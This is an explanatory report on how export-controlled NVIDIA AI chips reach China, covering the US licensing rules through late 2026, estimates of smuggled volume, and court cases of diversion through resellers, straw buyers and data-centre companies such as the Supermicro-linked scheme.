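# Smuggled NVIDIA AI chips in China: how they arrive, how many there are, and how far buyers can rely on them

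## The restricted chips, the export rules and what counts as smuggling

NVIDIA designs most of the chips that the world's AI developers use to train and run their systems. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most capable of these chips to China, and for most of that time its stated policy has been to refuse one. Chinese buyers have still obtained many of them, often through intermediaries in other countries who order servers as if for their own use and then send them to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 NVIDIA H100 chips had reached China in this way by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

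Some of the restricted chips that Chinese companies use were not smuggled. The companies bought some before the rules tightened and others under licence, and they rent others in data centres abroad. Distinguishing these from smuggled chips requires some knowledge of the chips and more of the rules, which have changed almost every year.

### The chips

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which an ordinary processor does slowly because it handles only a few operations at a time. NVIDIA's accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, descended from chips that drew the pictures in computer games. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the company turned towards AI after researchers in Toronto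 used its GPUs in 2012 to build a program that learned to recognise what was in a photograph.

A large AI model does not fit on one GPU. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 400 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. Engineers therefore split the model across several chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA mounts eight GPUs on a single board and connects them with links that carry data much faster than the network between machines. Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte build the board into a complete machine with power supplies, cooling and ordinary processors. This is why traders, lawful or not, mostly deal in servers, although NVIDIA also sells the A100 and H100 as single plug-in cards and its newest chips in racks of 72. NVIDIA's own eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and draws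 up to 10 kilowatts.

Chip counts alone are misleading because one B200 can do roughly as much arithmetic per second as eight A100s. H100-equivalents (H100e) correct for this by expressing capacity as a multiple of one H100's. Epoch AI compares chips by dense 8-bit operations per second, which exclude the extra speed a chip can gain by skipping zeros. It counts 400 A100s as 126 H100e, and its figures for individual smuggling cases imply that one B200 is about 2.5 H100e. The other values below follow from NVIDIA's published speeds.

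| Chip | Generation and year | Memory | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | H100e | US policy on licences for direct export to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere, 2020 | 40 or 80 GB | up to 2.0 | 0.3 | Case by case |
| H100 | Hopper, 2022 | 80 GB | 3.4 | 1.0 | Case by case |
| H200 | Hopper, 2024 | 141 GB | 4.8 | 1.0 | Case by case |
| H20 | Hopper, 2024, made for China | 96 GB | 4.0 | 0.15 | Case by case |
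| B200 | Blackwell, 2024–25 | about 190 GB | about 8 | about 2.5 | Presumption of refusal |
| B300 | Blackwell, 2025 | about 290 GB | about 8 | about 2.5 | Presumption of refusal |

The measure leaves out memory, and this omission matters most for the H20. When a finished model answers users' questions, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's numbers from memory, which the H20 does faster than an H100. Rating the H20 at a seventh of an H100 therefore understates its value for running a chatbot. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and the B300 has the same kind of advantage over the B200.

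### Four years of changing rules

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, released its first broad controls on advanced computing chips, along with controls on supercomputers and chip-making equipment. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised these controls a year later. The 2022 version applied to a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. The A100 and H100 exceeded both. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but were otherwise almost the same, and sold them lawfully to China for about a year.

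The October 2023 revision dropped the test of link speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main limit was a TPP of 4,800. The A100 has a TPP of about 5,000 and the H100 about 15,800, and the A800 and H800 also exceeded the limit. NVIDIA then designed the H20, with a TPP of just under 2,400, to stay below the limit.

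The revision also applied to Chinese companies abroad. Wise, Leonard and Young, trade specialists at the law firm Crowell & Moring, explain in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) that since 17 November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, even when the subsidiary operates in a third country. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration included the requirement in its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule. The trade was unsure whether the older requirement still held until 31 May 2026, when BIS issued guidance that it had applied throughout.

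US policy on the H20 changed twice within four months. In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement that in effect stopped sales. In July it reversed course, and in August it agreed to let sales go ahead in return for 15% of the revenue. But by then the Chinese government was restricting imports of the H20 and urging companies to buy Chinese chips, so the American reversal did not restore the trade.

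Something similar happened with the H200. President Trump announced in December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell it to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits that admit the H200 and exclude the Blackwell generation. The conditions are heavy:

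- The exporter must certify that the sale will delay no American order and take no manufacturing capacity from American customers.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment on US soil.
- The Chinese customer must screen its own users, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places.

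The testing requirement also lets the government collect its share. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government charges a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing from their Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC.

Beijing again restricted imports. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that by August China was admitting limited numbers under its own import licences and requiring companies to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason. The licensing route remained formally open but was little used.

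### The rules in December 2026

The latest change came into force on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule and added two licence requirements. Its text uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following a presidential order on vocabulary. The current position under this rule and the older controls is as follows.

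- Any restricted chip bound for China, including Hong Kong, or for Macau needs a licence. BIS reviews applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case if they ship from the United States and meet the January conditions. For everything else, and for any chip coming from a third country, it presumes refusal.
- A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs the same permission for chips it wants to install elsewhere, and here too BIS presumes refusal.
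- Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, as Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, explains, so long as monthly reports reach BIS.
- A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers.

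The last requirement restricts remote access, which the export rules had not previously covered. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS said that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The new rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). It is an interim rule, open to public comment until 19 January 2027. Congress may go further, and Nanos, Patel and Sherman expect more legislation, under the names RASA and MATCH (*No Red Flags*, 2026).

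### Who breaks which law

Diversion means moving a chip out of its lawful supply chain towards a buyer or country not allowed to have it. Transshipment is a form of diversion in which the sender routes the goods through a third country to hide that they are bound for China. Smuggling is the whole operation of getting a restricted chip into China without the required American licence, whether it crosses the border in a suitcase or in a container with paperwork that appears to be in order. The gray market is the open or semi-open trade in these chips inside China. A licensed sale is one that BIS has approved for a named customer on stated conditions. With remote access, the customer rents computing time on chips that stay outside China.

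| Kind of supply | Under US law | Under Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Whoever exports or re-exports the chip without a licence breaks the export rules, in whatever country that person acts | The importer may break customs rules by hiding the goods or lacking an import approval |
| Gray-market sale | The seller makes an unlicensed transfer, usually beyond the reach of US authorities | No offence |
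| Licensed sale | Lawful while the parties keep to the licence | Lawful with Beijing's import approval |
| Remote access | Lawful up to 12 million TPP; above that the supplier needs a licence | No import takes place |

US export rules apply to the product, so they also bind people outside the United States. They cover chips that factories in Taiwan make with American technology. They apply to the first export, each later shipment from one foreign country to another, and any transfer within a country. A Malaysian broker who sends a server from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen therefore breaks US law. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, but only if American prosecutors can get hold of the broker.

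Chinese resellers face less legal risk because, as Epoch AI points out, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. The riskiest part of a chip's journey is therefore outside China, and dealers can advertise the chip once it has arrived. Someone who imports an H200 without the approval that China now requires may be breaking Chinese rules, but a later sale in a Shenzhen market is a separate legal matter.

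A restricted chip in a Chinese data centre was not necessarily smuggled. An A100 may have arrived legally before October 2022, an H800 before October 2023, and an H200 under licence in 2026. No published US rule has ever provided a comparable legal route for the B200 or B300, so finding a server with either chip on the mainland is much stronger evidence of smuggling.

### Hard cases

A Chinese company that rents a server in Malaysia is not smuggling, because no chip enters China. On the usual reading, such rentals were also lawful until November 2026, provided that the server's owner was not a Chinese company. Since 2023, however, a supplier has needed a licence to sell the same server to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. The legality of a rental now also depends on whether the amount of computing exceeds a threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU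 Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, explains that BIS counts data centres that share their workload as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings. Operators already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. The law firm considers some of what BIS asserted about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

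A server sold lawfully to Singapore and later moved is harder to classify, because its status can change after the sale. Before 19 November 2026, a dealer needed no licence to ship an H100 server to a genuine Singaporean customer. If that customer later re-exported it to China without a licence, the server counts as smuggled from then on, although the dealer did nothing wrong. If the customer planned this from the start and lied about it, the first sale was already part of the diversion. Both cases can leave identical invoices, so investigators have to establish the customer's intent from messages and payments. Moving the server to Malaysia instead would not be smuggling, but it may be a first step towards it.

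Suppose BIS licenses an H200 for one Chinese company, which passes it to another that BIS has not approved. The first company breaks US law by making an unlicensed transfer. This is diversion rather than smuggling, because the chip entered China lawfully and the transfer happened inside the country. Estimates of China's computing power should count that chip only once, among the licensed imports. The approved company could also keep the H200 and let the other firm use it over the network. The January conditions forbid that too, but an inspector would find no hardware missing.

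The export rules also cover NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a consumer gaming card, because its TPP of about 5,300 exceeds the limit of 4,800. In 2023 BIS softened the effect by letting exporters give advance notice of such cards instead of applying for a full licence, and NVIDIA made a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, that Chinese shops could sell freely. A traveller who carries a suitcase of ordinary 4090s into China to sell, with neither notice nor licence, is smuggling in the same sense as someone who ships H100 servers. Each card counts as about a third of an H100e, but a thousand of them are a poor substitute for 330 H100s because each has only 24 gigabytes of memory and lacks the dedicated links that join the GPUs in a server.

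## Resellers, straw buyers and shipping routes

An NVIDIA server usually changes hands several times before it reaches its user. NVIDIA sells its boards to server makers, and large cloud companies may buy the finished servers directly from them. Smaller customers go through a distributor, which buys in bulk and gives credit, or a reseller, which finds the customer and assembles the order. A freight forwarder books the transport and prepares the customs papers. Prosecutors in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore have described in some detail how servers are diverted from this chain. Nearly all their cases center on a small or medium-sized firm between the server maker and the supposed user.

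### What each company in the chain knows

US export rules do not require a seller to guarantee where its goods end up. They forbid anyone to sell, finance, store or forward a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge in this sense includes awareness of a high probability, and a court may infer it from a decision not to look. Each company therefore has to ask reasonable questions about its customer and follow up warning signs. The standard is the same all along the chain, but the companies see very different things:

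- NVIDIA knows which server maker took which boards. On a large order it may also learn the name of the final customer and try to confirm it.
- The server maker knows its direct buyer and whatever that buyer has put in writing about the final user.
- A distributor knows the reseller, but may know the user only as a name on the order.
- The reseller may be the only seller that deals with the user at all. That puts it in the best position to catch a lie, and also to tell one.
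- The freight forwarder knows a delivery address and a description of the goods, and usually takes both from the customer who books the shipment.

Sellers of AI servers add their own checks. Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary sells B300 servers only to buyers on an approved list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. The buyer signs an agreement not to re-export the servers or sell them to barred customers, and an order for eight or more leads to a site inspection. (Taiwanese prosecutors put the threshold at more than eight, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).) Apart from the inspection, these checks rely on what the buyer declares.

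Sales records identify who pays for a machine, but they are a poor guide to where it will be installed. Singapore once accounted for 22% of NVIDIA's billings in a quarter, which made it look like the company's second-largest market. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reports that a government minister told Singapore's parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered there came to less than 1% of NVIDIA's revenue. The rest of what NVIDIA billed to Singapore went to other countries. This is not evidence of smuggling, since a multinational can order through its Singapore office for a data centre elsewhere.

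A domestic sale draws even less scrutiny. A distributor in California that sells H100s to a company in Texas needs no export licence, because it isn't exporting anything. If the Texan company then ships the chips abroad, it becomes the exporter and makes the declarations itself. After one such case, the law firm Arnold & Porter advised sellers to identify the end user even when the buyer is American, and to consider asking for a signed certificate (*DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025).

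### Small exporters in the United States

Operation Gatekeeper, the case that prompted this advice, has the firmest legal footing of those described here because its central defendant has admitted guilt. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's December 2025 announcement, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Over about eight months, Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

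Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, over the scheme, and the allegations against them remain unproven. Gong owned a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that his associates used straw buyers, who told sellers that the GPUs were for customers in the United States or in countries for which no licence was needed. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced the NVIDIA labels with those of an invented brand, and the export papers described the goods as ordinary computer parts.

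Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Prosecutors allege that Yuan recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm, agreed to have them keep quiet about China, and later discussed what story might persuade the authorities to release detained goods. The Justice Department says Gong and Yuan conspired "independently" with employees of that logistics firm and of a Chinese AI company. If so, the Chinese side was dealing with several American suppliers at once, and arresting one of them would not necessarily have cut off the others.

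The Florida case is much smaller. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, never took part in a property deal and that its two owners used it as a front to buy GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. An Alabama electronics company, whose owner is also a defendant, allegedly supplied the chips. The straw buyer and the reseller were separate businesses, but prosecutors say both knew where the chips were going. A certificate from the straw buyer would not have stopped the shipments, because the seller who should have questioned it was allegedly part of the plan.

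In two cases from the suburbs of Los Angeles, the accused ran the exporting company themselves. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for locating chips through the mobile network, describes both. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions with sending restricted GPUs to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged exports began in October 2022, the month of the first controls, and continued for almost three years. Forwarders have no use for AI servers themselves, so when one is listed as the recipient, the shipment's true destination is still unknown.

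The second case involves far more money. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a server business called Earthmade Computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle servers worth over $300 million to China. An FBI official also alleged that Lui had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the technology to the Chinese government. Most of the other announcements leave the final customer unnamed or describe it only as a company. Lui was indicted about two months ago, and no court has yet tested either claim.

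### Supposed end users in Asia

In other cases, a buyer abroad placed the order and falsely named an Asian company as the final user, and the seller had to decide whether to believe the claim.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, who lives in Hong Kong, and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes in unusual detail how their alleged plan failed. In October 2023 English, acting in the name of a Thai company, ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English certified that none would go there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the price.

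That month English asked the seller to include Zheng and Kelly in emails about an upcoming compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was among the recipients. In February the chip's manufacturer tried to confirm the Thai end user but could not. The sale never went through. In April English returned to the same seller with a second Thai company, a new certificate and an order for 500 servers, but that deal also failed.

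The checks worked, partly because the accused themselves brought a Chinese company into the correspondence. The failed review had no quick consequences. English could approach the same seller again two months later, and the arrests came almost two and a half years after the first order. In the meantime, according to the messages prosecutors quote, Kelly drafted an appeal for others to "act as a pass through partner for customers in China". Zheng allegedly objected only to the mention of China. A pass-through company presents itself as the final user of servers and then sends them on.

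Taiwan had stricter formal checks, but they did not stop the first shipments. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people in a case involving 130 B300 servers. According to Tom's Hardware, citing the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, a small trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech got onto Supermicro's approved list and declared that it would install all 130 servers in Taiwan. Albatron Technology, a publicly traded distributor of Supermicro products, placed the order for Flying Tiger. Because the order went through Albatron, Supermicro never directly examined Flying Tiger's side of the deal.

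The order was many times larger than the size that should trigger an on-site inspection. Prosecutors allege that people inside the supply chain kept the inspection requirement from disrupting the plan. The accused include two people who worked for Supermicro and an NVIDIA manager, identified only by the family name Chang, whom prosecutors call the "key figure" in authorising the release of the GPUs. According to ABC News, some defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan, and some allegedly created fake websites. NVIDIA said it would help the Taiwanese authorities resolve the allegations, and Supermicro said its own cooperation led to the arrests of its two former employees. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for Chang and three others.

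The motive is profit. Prosecutors estimate that reselling the 74 servers that reached China brought in more than $21.2 million in illicit profit, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* (2026). That is about $286,000 a server, more than the average of about $227,000 that buyers in the Thailand case had agreed to pay for a whole server, though those servers were of an older generation.

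The Singapore investigation has grown the most. It began with an anonymous tip and covered 22 people and companies by April 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). It centres on the Aperia group, a set of local technology companies. Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the group's chief executive, finance chief and head of sales of telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers bought between November 2023 and February 2025. They accuse a fourth person, Li Ming, of telling Supermicro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. The four had not entered pleas by July 2026, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*.

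On 13 November 2026 the police extended the case to Aperia's customers, charging Shi Bingzhe and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, over 917 servers that the companies allegedly acquired from Aperia International in 41 transactions. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), the legal theory is that if Aperia obtained the servers by lying to its suppliers, they were proceeds of crime, and anyone who took them while having reasonable grounds to believe this committed money laundering. NJ Global faces 35 counts and Superphi six, and the next hearing is on 4 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case*, 2026).

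These charges concern deceit, and they are weaker evidence about China than the headlines suggest. The original accusation was of a false promise not to transfer the servers to anyone but the authorised users, according to the charge sheets quoted in techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*. A court can convict on that without deciding where the servers ended up. The authorities believe that the servers probably contained items under US export control and that machines from Dell and Supermicro went on to Malaysia. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026) notes that in April 2026 it was still unclear whether Malaysia was their final destination. Malaysia has since opened its own inquiry into possible re-exports, but Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that it concerns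 hardware imported by a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

### What arrived and what did not

The table separates hardware that allegedly reached China from hardware that authorities stopped or buyers never obtained. Everything in it is an allegation except the two guilty pleas. The legal status given for each case comes from the latest announcement.

| Case | Period | Route | Reached China | Stopped or never obtained | Value | Legal status |
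|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | From the United States to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | H100s and H200s, number unknown | H100s and H200s, number unknown | At least $160 million, including attempts | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty (Oct 2025); Gong and Yuan charged |
| Florida (Janford Realtor) | Sept 2023 – Nov 2025 | Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s | Ten H100 machines and 50 H200s | $3.89 million in payments from China | Four people charged (Nov 2025) |
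| ALX Solutions | Oct 2022 – July 2025 | Singapore and Malaysia | Restricted GPUs, number unknown | Unknown | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged (Aug 2025) |
| Thailand | From May 2023 | Thailand (planned) | None | 600 servers with restricted chips, then 500 more | About $170 million for the first order, including 150 other servers | Three people charged (March 2026) |
| Earthmade Computer | Into 2025 at least, when the RTX 5090 came out | Malaysia and Singapore | Servers with A100, H100, RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 GPUs, number unknown | Unknown | Over $300 million | Owner charged (Oct 2026) |
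| Taiwan | Between 2025 and Aug 2026 | 50 servers via Indonesia, 16 direct, 8 via Japan and Hong Kong | 74 B300 servers | 56 B300 servers | Over $21.2 million in profit on the 74 | Nine people charged (Aug 2026) |
| Singapore (Aperia and its customers) | Nov 2023 – Feb 2025 | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | Not established | Unknown | Over $100 million for 917 servers | Five people and six companies charged (Feb 2025 – Nov 2026) |

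Only the Florida and Taiwan cases have a count in both columns. The 400 A100s that the Florida group is said to have delivered amount to 126 H100e. If the ten H100 machines held the usual eight chips each, the authorities stopped about 130 H100e, slightly more than got through. In Taiwan, the single lot of 74 modern servers holds 592 chips, or roughly 1,500 H100e, which is about twelve times the computing power of the Florida deliveries. The 56 servers that customs officers intercepted hold about 1,100 H100e. Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, reports that the papers for the intercepted servers named Japan as their destination.

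The dollar figures are harder to use. Gatekeeper's $160 million includes both completed and attempted exports. Subtracting the $50 million that the authorities seized would not reliably give the value of the completed exports, because that sum includes cash and the announcement does not link all of it to Hsu's shipments. Earthmade's $300 million covers gaming cards as well as data-centre chips, so converting it into H100e requires knowing the proportions.

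The number of GPUs in the 917 servers is also uncertain. At eight chips each, they would hold more than 7,300 GPUs. But *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) puts the purchases at just "more than US$100 million". If the true total is close to that, the average price was about $110,000 per server, half of what the Thailand buyers agreed to pay. Some of the 917 may have held weaker or fewer GPUs, and the police say only that such servers may contain NVIDIA chips.

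Even so, the cases differ in scale. The payments from China in the Florida case were less than a seventieth of the value of Earthmade's alleged shipments, even though both exporters were small private companies. An intermediary's size is therefore a poor guide to the size of its trade. A small firm doesn't need a large stock or a long credit history if its customers pay in advance, and the transfers in the Florida and Gatekeeper cases suggest that Chinese customers paid at least partly in advance.

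In every case someone allegedly lied about who would use the hardware or where it was going, and most of the routes pass through Southeast Asia. The region has real data centres and demand, so an order from Malaysia or Thailand is not suspicious in itself. The American exporters mainly had to get goods past customs officers, who see a declaration and perhaps a crate. The groups in Thailand, Taiwan and Singapore first had to satisfy a supplier, which takes a believable company and, in the Taiwanese case, allegedly took help from the supplier's own staff. The Taiwanese case is also the only one in which prosecutors describe an NVIDIA employee as a participant.

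Court cases probably understate how often diversion succeeds, because intercepted shipments tend to lead to prosecutions while successful deliveries are hard to notice. The roughly even split between delivered and stopped hardware in the Florida and Taiwan cases therefore probably overstates the share that authorities stop. Even the operations they uncovered had allegedly gone on for a long time, the ALX exports for 33 months before the charges and Aperia's purchases for about 15 months before the first arrests. Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators in the Californian cases had to reconstruct the diversion from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had gone.

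## Diversion through data-centre companies: the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

The Thai company's order for 750 servers fell through after the chip's manufacturer failed to confirm that the company would really use them. Most small trading firms face the same difficulty because they have no obvious use for so much hardware. A company that rents out computing power can easily explain such an order, since its business involves owning thousands of servers.

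The known cases suggest that diversion through data-centre companies accounts for a large share of smuggled chips. Epoch AI lists twelve publicly alleged cases of diversion, totalling about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for about 252,000. People at Supermicro allegedly sold servers containing 141,000 H100e to a Southeast Asian company that passed them on to China. Another 111,000 H100e appear to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Moving the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's overall estimate would take about five schemes the size of the alleged Supermicro one, but more than 5,000 the size of the Florida operation.

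The list probably exaggerates the imbalance, because a scheme worth billions attracts more investigators and reporters than one worth a few million. Small traders account for a tenth of the volume in the list, but their real share may well be higher. Epoch AI also discounts both large cases when it turns allegations into an estimate.

### Why a huge order from a data-centre company looks normal

Megaspeed was founded in 2023, and its business was soon far larger than any reseller's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*, cites a Reuters review of company records that include $13.3 billion of deals for NVIDIA hardware. One order was worth $804 million, nearly five times the Thai order. A supplier would immediately question an order of that size from a small electronics shop, but when a cloud company places it, and even larger ones later,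 they look like business growth.

Money from China is also weaker evidence of diversion here than in the Gatekeeper case, where it was a strong sign that something was wrong. The Megaspeed records include $3.6 billion of deposits involving a unit of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, but a cloud company may have Chinese customers who only want to rent its servers. On the usual reading of the rules, such rentals were lawful until November 2026. A large deposit from a Chinese company is therefore to be expected whether the servers stay in Malaysia or go on to Shenzhen.

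A data-centre company can also have unused servers without looking suspicious. Buildings open late, and connecting to the electricity grid can take longer than delivering the machines, so new servers may spend months in a warehouse. The company can also install some of the servers it buys and send the rest on. It then has real customers, landlords and electricity bills to show a supplier who asks.

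All this makes a data-centre company well suited to act as a pass-through company. The server maker first ships the servers to the company's own address in, say, Malaysia. Until November 2026 an honest shipment of this kind needed no licence. If the shipment is dishonest, its papers can still be accurate in every respect except who will use the machines. Once the company has the servers, they travel on with a new sender and new papers. The server maker sees none of these papers, so if it later reviews its own files, it will find a complete and orderly sale.

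A company can forge a lease for a large data centre more easily than it can fake the power connection needed to run one. Epoch AI estimates that the servers in the Supermicro case held about 80,000 chips, which would fill 10,000 eight-GPU machines. At 10 kilowatts each, those machines would draw about 100 megawatts at full load, before cooling. Suppliers could therefore ask buyers to show that they have enough power, although a company that already runs large data centres may be able to do so even if it plans to divert the chips.

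Smaller operators have presented themselves in the same way. One of the three Aperia companies now facing fraud charges in the Singapore case is called Aperia Cloud Services (II), according to the Singapore Police Force (2026).

### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993 and was a senior vice-president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor for the company whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". The indictment does not name Supermicro, but the company has acknowledged that the case concerns its people.

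In the Supermicro case, people inside the seller allegedly recruited the buyer, whereas in most of the cases described so far a dishonest buyer approached the seller. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, what to order in its own name. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The hardware included H100, H200 and B200 chips. False records presented Company-1 as the end user, and the defendants knew better than any outsider what Supermicro would want those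 records to show.

The March indictment alleges that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often describe all of these servers as diverted, but the indictment gives a figure for diverted servers for only one short period, alleging that at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. For the rest, it states that Company-1 could not store or use the servers it was buying and that "most of the servers" went to China through brokers. Epoch AI, which quotes this passage, therefore assumes that the diverted servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

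At Epoch AI's ratio of chips to dollars, even the $510 million would buy roughly 16,000 GPUs, which would have left for China in about three weeks. By comparison, the 74 servers that allegedly reached China in the Taiwanese case held 592 GPUs.

Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a close reading of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors say Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that suggested Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its servers.

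Prosecutors allege that the group placed thousands of non-working replicas in the warehouses where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Some were in place for a Supermicro audit in August 2025, three months after the rush of shipments in the spring. The group allegedly set up some of the same replicas again for a Commerce Department inspection that December, and surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

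On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, which AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Sun entered the plea under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial on three counts with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison. Chang faces the same charges and is a fugitive.

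Sun's plea makes it very hard to argue that no scheme existed, but it settles less about the other two defendants. Liaw, for example, can still deny knowing where the servers were going. Prosecutors do not have to prove any particular number of machines to get a conspiracy conviction.

Supermicro is not a defendant and says that the three deceived it. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said so in a letter to stakeholders in March, and in December the company blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process. It has cut ties with all three. Its independent directors have opened an investigation into the affair and the company's wider export compliance, with help from an outside law firm and a consultancy.

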